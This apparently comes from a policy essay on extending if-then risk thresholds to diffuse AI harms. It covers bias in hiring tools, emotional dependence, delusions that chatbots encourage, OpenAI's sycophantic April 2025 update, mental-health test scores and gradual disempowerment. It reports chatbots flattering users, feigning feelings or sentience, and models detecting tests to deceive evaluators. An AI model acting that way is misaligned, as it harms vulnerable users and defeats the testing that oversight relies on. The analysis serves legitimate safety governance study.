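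Greater ability can reduce some kinds of bias. If the tool in the table improved to a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false-positive rate would fall from 0.20 to 0.05 for one group and from 0.05 to about 0.01 for the other. The gap between the groups would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 4. But the impact ratio would stay at 0.40, because it reflects the base rates. Greater ability could also make bias worse, since a more capable model might be better at guessing someone's background from their hobbies or phrasing and could use the guess against them.

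A cut-off for bias therefore works better as a quality limit, like the maximum level of a contaminant in food. A company could refuse to sell a recruitment tool with an impact ratio below 0.80 until it had validated or corrected the tool, and repeat the test after each major update. The same limit would apply to a simple filter and to the most advanced model, so testers would not need to know how capable either was.

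One could object that this is still an if-then rule, since it has all four parts of an if-then commitment. Proposals to define an intolerable level of discrimination for frontier models would take the same form. A defender of the current division can reply that the trigger isn't a capability, and that this matters in practice. A company can get back below a limit on bias by correcting the product, whereas a model that can help someone build a weapon usually keeps that ability. Its safeguards therefore have to stay in place for as long as people can use the model.

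The reply justifies a different kind of threshold, but not the absence of one. Premise 3 is false for hiring tools with a defined use and adequate data. It is more plausible for a general-purpose chatbot that a manager casually asks to rank CVs. The developer could have tested beforehand whether changing a name changes the ranking, but nobody may ever collect the data needed to calculate an impact ratio.

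## Emotional dependence and mental-health harm

An auditor can test a hiring tool for bias by changing the name on an application and comparing the results. Nobody has an equivalent test for a chatbot that leaves some of its users lonelier, because the harm happens in users' lives over weeks or months and the developer sees only the conversations.

Chatbots could damage people's mental health in several ways. Someone might come to rely on a chatbot emotionally, at the expense of friends, work or health. A chatbot might reinforce a delusion by agreeing with grandiose or paranoid ideas, or respond badly to a person in crisis, for instance by failing to direct a suicidal user to help. Some of these harms are more diffuse than others. A tester can find a bad reply to a suicidal user in a single conversation, but emotional reliance can build up over hundreds of conversations that each look harmless.

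### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups are evidence of cause and effect.

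| Comparison after four weeks | Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |

These effects are small. Loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so the largest effect on loneliness is about a twentieth of the usual spread between people. The largest effect on dependence is about 15 percent of the spread. The estimates are also not purely causal, because the researchers adjusted for daily time spent with the chatbot, which itself depended on the version people had. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text.

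More worryingly, participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have both felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but that could have been due to the season.

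A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary use by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collecting 4,076 survey responses. Most sampled users had fairly neutral or practical conversations, and a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In the trial, people who had used companion chatbots before also ended up more dependent on ChatGPT.

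Together, the two studies show that ordinary usage data can be misleading. On the platform, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned the format at random, emotional cues were more common in text. The two analyses counted cues somewhat differently, but a likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

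The trial provides little evidence about severe harm. Its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. If a chatbot made 3 in every 1,000 users more isolated, as in the example at the start, a trial of this size would include about three such users.

Research published in 2026 hasn't settled the matter. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, far larger than any effect in the table. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and,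 through that, lower well-being. However, people who are already losing touch with friends may be more likely to keep using a companion.

It isn't clear what to call people's emotional involvement with AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* on a review of 12 studies. The review found meaningful bonds between people and chatbots or robots, but not enough evidence to call them true attachment or a distinct addiction. A developer that wanted to limit "dependence" would first have to decide how much involvement counts.

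### Delusions that a chatbot encourages

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues described the evidence on delusions as mainly case reports, viewpoints and simulated experiments, along with one published analysis from Denmark. They searched the health records of a large US medical centre to estimate how common such delusions are. Such records miss anyone who never sought treatment or whose doctor didn't ask about chatbots.

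The main suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users often rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites a count of almost 300 documented cases and models how sycophancy could make someone confident of an outlandish belief. In the model, this can happen even to a user who weighs evidence perfectly rationally. Restricting the chatbot to facts makes it less likely but doesn't prevent it, presumably because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention.

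*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses real conversations from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. In every case, the chatbot had claimed romantic or close platonic feelings for the user and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. These behaviours would be a good warning sign if other users seldom encountered them, but the study can't establish this because it covers only people who reported harm. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that the danger comes from the user's vulnerability combined with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors. If so, a reply that is harmless to most people could be dangerous to a few.

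A developer can still test for the chatbot's part in that combination. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to build 677 conversation histories, and checks whether a model given those histories shows any of 16 behaviours linked to such spirals. Current chatbots show these behaviours. Developers can use the test to compare models before release, but they can't use it to estimate how many people a given model would harm.

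### More than a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts the total at more than 800 million weekly users, which gives these numbers:

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Out of 800 million users | Out of 80 million users |
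|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 56,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 120,000 |

The last column shows a product with a tenth of the users and the same rates. A limit on the rate would treat the two products alike, but a limit on the number of cases would not.

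The table counts people who show signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal or manic in any given week even without using a chatbot, and some may get useful help from one. The groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

The figures are uncertain even as counts of distress, because the signs are so rare. Suppose 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 504,000 people and wrongly flag about 799,000. The measured rate would be 0.16 percent, more than twice the true one, and about six in ten of the flagged users would be flagged wrongly. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of the others, the measured rate would rise to 0.26 percent without any change in the users.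 OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

A detector also relies only on text, so it might flag a novelist writing a manic character and miss someone who hides their symptoms. Experts don't always agree on how a chatbot should respond. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in these areas as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time.

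### The over-agreeable update of April 2025

Developers can correct many diffuse harms after release, which is one of their better reasons for not setting thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a useful test of that reason because the company described what went wrong. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

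Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this was poor reassurance because people tend to like sycophantic models. The only warning came from some expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and user results and launched the update.

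The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the release began.

This supports the case for correction after release, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The change was sudden, users could see it in the model's tone, and OpenAI could restore an earlier version. If a chatbot had been slightly too agreeable from the start, users would have had nothing to compare it with. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The restored version might still have been too agreeable, and *DelusionEval* suggests that the problem outlasted GPT-4o.

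Even a quick correction comes too late for some people. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025. If a faulty update seriously harmed one in a million of them before OpenAI withdrew it, that would be more than 400 people.

Several lawsuits allege harm of this kind, including claims, noted in *DelusionEval*, that GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death case over a US teenager and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. It is hard to establish what part a chatbot played in someone's death, but if any of these allegations are true, the harm to that person was irremediable.

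### Scores without a pass mark

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was proxy measurements or testers' impressions. Its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to the tests for future models. On the first version of the reliance test, an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 97 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the previous GPT-5.

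OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both versions scored slightly worse than their predecessors on emotional reliance. Early measurements on real users suggested an improvement for GPT-5.1 Thinking and, less certainly, a decline for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI released both and kept investigating. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 System Card* reported an emotional reliance score of 78.5 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 95.5 percent for its successor.

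OpenAI has since moved to a more realistic test, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model and try to draw out bad replies. The result is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, compares the updated GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced in ChatGPT:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Change in messages that break policy |
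|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 0.9% to 1.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 1.1% to 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 3.3% to 9.9% |

The scores apply to single messages, so the chance of at least one failure grows over a conversation. If failures were independent, a model that complied 96.1 percent of the time would break the policy at least once in about 55 percent of 20-reply conversations, compared with about 20 percent for a model that complied 98.9 percent of the time. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, and OpenAI designs the tests to be much harder than normal use, so these figures aren't estimates of how often ordinary users encounter failures.

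Only the decline on self-harm was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway. It said that experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and that it would investigate why the results differed. Releasing the model may have been the right decision, but the failure to find an increase is limited reassurance. OpenAI had warned in its report on GPT-5.1 that such experiments have wide margins of error, because bad replies are very rare and the experiments are fairly small.

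The August report mentions a "safety bar" that a model's behaviour should meet, but gives no score for it. The same is true of OpenAI's September report on the GPT-6 models, which lists numerical cut-offs for each biological test but compares mental-health scores only with those of earlier models. On the mental-health tests, GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

If OpenAI compares each model only with the previous one, small declines could add up without any of them seeming to matter. A fixed pass mark would catch this, much as the fixed 2021 baseline does for biology.

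### Rules triggered by the user's state

A rule can also depend on a chatbot user's condition. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, allows a company to operate one only if it maintains a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must include referring them to a crisis service. This is an if-then rule, but it applies to every conversation with a companion chatbot, however capable the model.

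The rule doesn't require anyone to show that the chatbot caused the user's distress, which is the hardest problem in this area. It can also work with an inaccurate detector. About six in ten alerts in the earlier example were false, which would be unacceptable if each one led to a police visit but matters little if the user just sees a helpline number. OpenAI uses similar triggers to pass sensitive conversations to safer models and to suggest breaks during long sessions.

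Emotional reliance is harder to cover this way, because few people say that they are becoming dependent. For children, the California law instead requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. Time spent is easy to measure, and in the four-week trial it was the factor most consistently linked with worse outcomes. But the trial didn't show that time caused those outcomes, so it is unclear whether a three-hour limit, or even a one-hour limit, would help much.

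### Would a pass mark be a threshold?

If OpenAI promised not to release any model that scored below 95 percent on the self-harm test until it had retrained and retested the model, the promise would have all four parts of an if-then commitment. It would have delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI already promises to block launches over bad behaviour, and the main thing missing from that promise is a published pass mark. The pass mark would be a quality limit, like the one for hiring tools, rather than a capability threshold.

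OpenAI could object that it keeps making these tests harder, so a score of 95 percent might mean something different next year. It could deal with this by keeping one version of each test unchanged for release decisions and using newer versions for research. It would also have to decide in advance what happens when tests with simulated users and experiments with real users give conflicting results, as they did in August.

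A stronger objection is that a good score might not mean less harm. The tests measure whether replies follow OpenAI's policies, and none of the trials tested whether models with better scores leave people better off. The link between scores and harm is fairly direct for suicidal users, since clinicians have some idea of what a dangerous reply looks like. Premise 3, the claim that diffuse harms lack a trigger, a test and a safeguard, is therefore weak for crisis responses but much stronger for emotional reliance. A chatbot could give an acceptable reply every time and still take the place of a user's friends, because the user can talk to it at any time and for as long as they like.

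## Whether the difference lies in the harms or in the choice of tests

A developer could set a usable limit on bad replies to suicidal users, or on bias in a hiring tool, but would struggle to set one on emotional reliance. Critics of the current division think much of the difficulty with diffuse harms comes from how developers test. Companies mostly test what a model can do in isolation before release. If they measured how often it behaves badly and what happens to the people who use it, more diffuse harms might have workable triggers.

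The weak version of this counterclaim is only that numerical limits for diffuse harms are possible. The middle version adds that tests before release could predict these harms if developers paid for studies with people, followed participants for longer and used data from real use. The strong version is that developers should hold back a model that exceeds such a limit until its safeguards are in place, just as they should with a model past a catastrophic threshold.

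Ease of testing doesn't seem to decide which harms developers include in their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the frameworks put less emphasis on some prominent risks, including non-consensual intimate imagery. Yet a threshold would probably work better for this harm than for most. A tester can check for it by asking an image model to produce such an image, each image has an identifiable victim, and refusal is a suitable safeguard.

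### Limits that exist on paper

The most detailed case for the weak version comes from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Their first draft, from November 2024, covered only capabilities that malicious users could exploit. After workshops with people from industry, universities and civil society, they added harms that build up, such as discrimination and job losses. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because waiting for certainty would mean acting after the damage. Some of their proposals are much more exact than others:

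| Risk | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Weapons | The model raises an attacker's chance of success, or the accuracy of an attack plan, by at least 25 percentage points |
| Deceiving evaluators | The model can tell a test from real use at least 60 percent of the time |
| Discrimination | Bias exceeds industry standards and leads to a substantial disparity in outcomes |
| Misinformation | False output causes immediate severe harm, which rapid spread could make worse |
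| Job losses | The system can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate mitigation, leaving large groups impoverished |

For discrimination, Raman and colleagues add that a ratio of outcomes between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity, provided auditors also check combinations of characteristics such as race and sex. This is close to the four-fifths rule, but the range needs a small correction because the result can depend on which rate is divided by the other. A ratio of 0.82 passes, but dividing the same two rates the other way round gives 1.22, which fails.

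A proposed template for misinformation sets a limit at which the spread of false content rises by "x%" and engagement passes "y%". This shows what a limit could look like, but developers can't test against it until someone chooses x and y.

The weapons figure is more exact but not much better grounded. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 to 20 percent, the increase would fall short of 25 points, even though the novice would be twenty times as likely to succeed. A 20 percent chance is also well above the 10 percent in Karnofsky's example. Raman and colleagues describe their weapons figures as provisional, and any figure for bias or manipulation would have to start out as provisional too.

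The division comes partly from how capability thresholds are defined. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, defines them as points where "specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations." Even a precise limit on bias can't meet that definition, because it concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. But the trigger in an if-then commitment doesn't have to be a capability, and one developer has already used other kinds of triggers.

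### xAI's limits on behaviour

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) made two rates of behaviour conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

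Both limits were for catastrophic risks. xAI set the limit on restricted questions to prevent misuse, and the limit on dishonesty to reduce the risk of losing control of a model. It also measured sycophancy because of the risk of losing control, but set no limit on it. Sycophancy is also the main suspected cause of delusions that chatbots encourage, so a developer that already runs this test could use the result to address both problems.

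Limits on how often a model gives harmful replies arguably suit diffuse harms better than weapons risks. An attacker may need only one useful answer. If a model answers 5 percent of restricted questions, someone who makes twenty independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The harm from flattery depends more on the total number of flattering replies, so halving the rate could roughly halve the harm.

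xAI's experience also shows how little a written number can achieve. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary on an earlier version with the same limits, calls them "near-meaningless." It objects that xAI played down the MASK result for a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, because it didn't expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. The written limit made no exception for coding models. MASK, the commentary adds, has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

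Six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) replaced the numerical limits with risk tiers and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence." The weak version of the counterclaim, that a company can set a numerical limit on behaviour, is therefore true, but such a limit is useful only if it is strict enough to matter, measures something linked to the harm, and stays in force when a model fails to meet it.

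### Measuring things that people dispute

Better tests won't help if manipulation and dependence are too vague to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that "evaluating GenAI systems is a social science measurement challenge." Social scientists have been measuring disputed concepts such as democracy and media bias for more than fifty years.

Their method begins with everything people might mean by a concept and narrows it to an explicit definition. Researchers then design ways to measure what the definition describes, apply them, and check the results. For text that demeans social groups, the definition might list patterns such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. Trained readers could count those patterns in a model's output. Members of the groups might object that the list leaves out slurs or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational."

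The method separates disputes about whether a definition captures what matters from disputes about whether a test measures what the definition describes. Developers often treat the two as one. A developer could define emotional dependence as a fall in time spent with friends combined with distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Critics could then challenge that definition before anyone built a test around it.

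Wallach and colleagues find the same vagueness in tests of ability. Educators and philosophers dispute what mathematical reasoning is, and some benchmark scores for it are related to how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. So having a disputed concept doesn't distinguish diffuse harms from capabilities. But a clear definition doesn't guarantee a useful test. One of the checks Wallach and colleagues use is whether a measurement predicts anything outside the test, and OpenAI's emotional-reliance scores haven't yet passed it.

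### What longer studies could predict

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues come closest to the middle version in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), where they write that "measuring real-world performance does not mean waiting until risks manifest." Their co-authors work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as at universities, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) had already described the gaps in safety testing as tractable.

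Misinformation is one of the examples Weidinger and colleagues give. Researchers can check whether a model's claims are true by reading its output. To find out whether people believe the claims, they need a study with participants, and to see how the claims spread, they have to examine social networks and news sites. A developer that only reads the output has measured just part of the harm. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023, which found that fewer than 6 percent took account of how people interact with the technology.

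Weidinger and colleagues don't claim that studies before release would be enough. Drugs go through staged trials, but some side effects appear only in wider use. A US database of health problems reported after vaccination helped researchers discover heart inflammation linked to Covid-19 vaccines, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues want developers to combine early tests with monitoring, and to use the results of monitoring to improve the tests.

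The imaginary chatbot isolates 3 in every 1,000 users. If 5 percent of people would become more isolated over six months without it, the chatbot raises this to 5.3 percent. A proper trial would need about 85,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and at $100 per person it would cost $17 million.

A large developer could afford this, but time is a bigger obstacle than money. GPT-5.2 came out about a month after GPT-5.1, so a six-month trial of GPT-5.1 would have ended long after the model was replaced. The laboratory trial of novices in biology had the same problem.

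A staged release could help with both catastrophic risks and diffuse harms. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recommends that developers start the most dangerous models in small, tightly controlled settings and expand only after an evaluation at each stage. A company could release a chatbot in a similar way, first giving a new version to 85,000 randomly chosen users and leaving another 85,000 on the old one. If the new version makes 3 in 1,000 users socially isolated, the trial would harm about 255 people, compared with 300,000 in a full release to 100 million.

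Random assignment would also address the worry that lonely people choose to use chatbots more. But if both versions increased people's isolation equally, comparing them would not reveal it, so the developer would also need a group without a chatbot.

Developers could use these slow studies to find out which quick tests predict harm, by running the quick tests on every model and then following its users for months. But after ten models they would have only ten comparisons, and the users and products would have changed by then. The middle version is plausible for harms that appear within months and that researchers can ask people about. It is much less plausible for a loss of trust in public information, which might take a decade and affect people who never use the model.

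### Choices that change the answer

Even with good data, a developer has to decide how to count harms. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) want regulators to add up minor reports of harm, as epidemiologists do. If 200 hospitals each treat one patient a year whose delusions a chatbot encouraged, someone who sees all 200 cases has much more reason to raise the alarm than any single hospital does.

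Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers mostly test with a typical adult in mind, while children and older people may be less able to judge what a chatbot is or to stop using it. For example, if a model harms 2 percent of its teenage users and 0.1 percent of everyone else, and a tenth of its users are teenagers, the overall rate is 0.29 percent. The model would meet a limit of 0.5 percent for all users, even though the rate among teenagers is four times that limit.

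The choice of comparison matters as much. Raman and colleagues warn against judging each release of downloadable weights only by how much risk it adds beyond the previous release, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy." Google's manipulation study compared Gemini 3 Pro with a set of cards and with an older model, and only the comparison with the cards gives much cause for worry. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 for biology but with its own recent models for mental health, though nothing about the two harms requires this difference.

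Researchers' priorities affect which tests exist. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, about 1.1 percent studied people and 0.8 percent drew on systems in use, compared with 10.5 and 4.8 percent of papers on AI ethics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4 percent of corporate papers and 6 percent of academic ones dealt with high-risk areas of deployment. None of the papers in its sample covered the risks of addiction to AI or relationships with it.

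A field that rarely studies users is unlikely to produce good tests of what happens to them, which supports the middle version. But few conference papers cover catastrophic risks either. Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations and one about biological risk. Companies publish much of that work in their own safety reports, so paper counts are a poor measure of how funding is distributed.

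Silva and Oduro also make a more political claim, that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake." None of the safety abstracts they classified mentions Black communities. However, they acknowledge that their definitions place most research on social bias under ethics, and they read only titles and abstracts. Their separate measures of vocabulary and publication venue show that safety researchers seldom discuss racial harm. This fits Silva and Oduro's explanation, but it also fits the developers' explanation that they put the largest harms first.

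### Whether a diffuse harm should delay a release

None of these critics states the strong version outright for diffuse harms in general. Raman and colleagues reject part of it, writing that "not all thresholds warrant an immediate halt in development or deployment." For misinformation, they would keep an unreliable model out of sensitive uses such as healthcare and require work on its weaknesses, but might still allow its release for other purposes.

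Silva and Oduro object that most frameworks contain no trigger for racial harm, but they don't ask developers to hold back a model that meets such a trigger. They identify NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks as partial exceptions. NVIDIA's requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", which can lead to a delay but doesn't guarantee one. Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes from ordinary use.

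Williams and Scurrell go a little further. They divide users by stage of life and type of vulnerability, and would require developers to have a test, a baseline and an escalation point for each combination before deployment. A company could meet this requirement by running every test, so it obliges developers to look for harm more than to delay deployment when the results are bad.

Developers have come closer to the strong version than their critics have, though only for persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI's first framework would have blocked the release of a model that scored High for persuasion. xAI now lists harmful manipulation, a term from the European Union's code of practice, as one of its four main areas of risk, and says it will release a model only if the risks are acceptable. This is a duty to delay, but the numerical limits are gone, so an outsider can't tell what would trigger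 it.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that a developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. A company that added bias to its list would still decide for itself how much bias the public should tolerate. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 percent of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for systemic risks. Third-party thresholds would be an improvement for weapons as well as for bias, so the objection is about who makes the promise and doesn't settle which harms the promise should cover.

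### Do the objections also count against weapons thresholds?

Defenders of applying if-then thresholds only to catastrophic risks can reply that diffuse harms involve disputed values and uncertain causes, that companies would game the targets, that no suitable safeguard exists, and that stopping a release would be excessive. Each of these reasons would support treating the two differently only if it applied less strongly to catastrophic risks.

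One objection to thresholds for diffuse harms is that people disagree about the values involved, such as which kind of fairness matters and where persuasion becomes manipulation. People also disagree about catastrophes. Kasirzadeh points out that Anthropic's original minimum of thousands of deaths had no rigorous justification, and that setting such a number raises the question of who has the authority to put a value on human life. But nearly everyone wants AI models to give terrorists less help, and the disagreement is over how much help is acceptable. Improving one measure of fairness can worsen another, so a developer can't be cautious on every measure at once. The objection is therefore stronger against limits on bias than against weapons thresholds, but it has almost no force against a limit on replies that encourage suicide.

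Catastrophic risks, like diffuse harms, can have several interacting causes. Kasirzadeh criticises Anthropic's first policy for counting only the damage that a single model causes directly. An attacker could combine several models that are each below the threshold, or a model could contribute to a war by speeding up an arms race. Diffuse harms are easier to study in one way, because researchers can randomly assign people to chatbots and measure small changes in loneliness, while nobody can run a comparable experiment with an epidemic. Developers can describe how a weapon would cause harm, but they have hardly any cases to observe. They can observe millions of chatbot users, though it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed to any loneliness.

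A company could game a test by training its chatbot to recommend calling a friend in every test conversation, while the product still kept people talking for hours. Companies could game weapons tests too, and in those tests the model itself may also try to deceive the testers. Raman and colleagues set a 60 percent limit to catch models that can recognise a test, but they concede that a deceptive model could answer at random and score 50 percent. Kasirzadeh adds that companies might argue for a higher minimum number of deaths so that their systems count as less risky. Gaming is, if anything, a greater danger for catastrophic thresholds, because a false result on a weapons test might come to light only after an attack, whereas data from ordinary use can expose a chatbot that does well only in tests.

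**Missing safeguards.** *Affective AI Safety* (2026) attributes emotional harms to "specific design and training choices", which implies that developers can make different ones. They can train a model to flatter less, though it is harder to stop people from preferring a companion who is always available. Raman and colleagues considered virtually all weapons safeguards unreliable in early 2025, because determined users could bypass them or retrain the model. Few lonely users make that much effort to get a chatbot to flatter them. The objection is much more convincing for job losses. Raman and colleagues suggest basic income as one possible mitigation, but no AI company can introduce it nationally, so none can promise to have that safeguard ready.

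Pausing is expensive whatever the reason, and even for catastrophic risks, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. But delay has another drawback with diffuse harms, because users keep the old model, which may be worse. If OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 had narrowly failed a limit on bias, holding it back would have left people with a model that did much worse in tests of emotional reliance. For weapons, the old model is usually less capable and therefore safer. A sensible rule for diffuse harms would be to compare a new model with the one it replaces as well as with a fixed limit, delay it if it is worse on a serious harm, and otherwise restrict particular uses, as Raman and colleagues suggest for healthcare.

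### Gradual disempowerment

Catastrophic and diffuse harms are usually easy to tell apart because the diffuse ones seem smaller. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a harm that would be both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a series of ordinary advances in AI could erode human influence over the main systems of society, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently limits its future. In their account, existing trends and incentives would be enough to cause this. A company might replace its managers because AI is cheaper, and a government might then do the same with its officials, without anyone deciding that people should lose control.

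*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also by Kasirzadeh, contrasts its account of accumulating harm with that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for one decisive moment. His definition excludes any accumulation of harms, however bad the result. The exclusion comes from how he counts harm, much as California's exclusion of scattered deaths comes from the phrase "single incident".

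Gradual disempowerment, if it is a real danger, would easily be severe enough for OpenAI's criteria. It would also be new since 2021, and it might have no remedy, because people who had lost power might be unable to get it back. OpenAI therefore couldn't exclude it as small or easy to correct, as it might exclude bias. It would most clearly fail the measurability criterion, because a developer has no particular capability to test for. Kulveit and colleagues say that the loss of influence could happen "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities."

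A different test could still provide a trigger. If people make all the important decisions in some area today, and AI systems take over 7 percent of the remaining human share each year, people will make 48 percent of the decisions after ten years and 11 percent after thirty. A rule triggered by a loss of more than 10 percent in a year would never take effect, but one triggered when the human share falls below half of today's level would take effect in the tenth year.

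Someone would have to collect the figures, which is feasible for some kinds of work. In its 2025 framework, for example, xAI said it might publish the share of its code that its models write. But the number of decisions AI makes is only a rough sign of who has influence, because a person who approves every AI recommendation without reading it still counts as making the decision.

Finding a safeguard to go with the trigger would be harder. If twenty companies sell similar models and one stops, its customers can move to the other nineteen, and the human share keeps falling. Removing a dangerous ability wouldn't help either, because the harm comes from using the models for things they do well. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes in society, and a developer can't have any of these ready before its next release.

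The hypothesis is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises both Kulveit and colleagues' account and Kasirzadeh's, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. Voters, workers or governments might interrupt that progress well before the tenth year in the example. A limit fixed in advance would have to bind every developer and the organisations that use their models, so a government would be better placed than any AI company to promise it.
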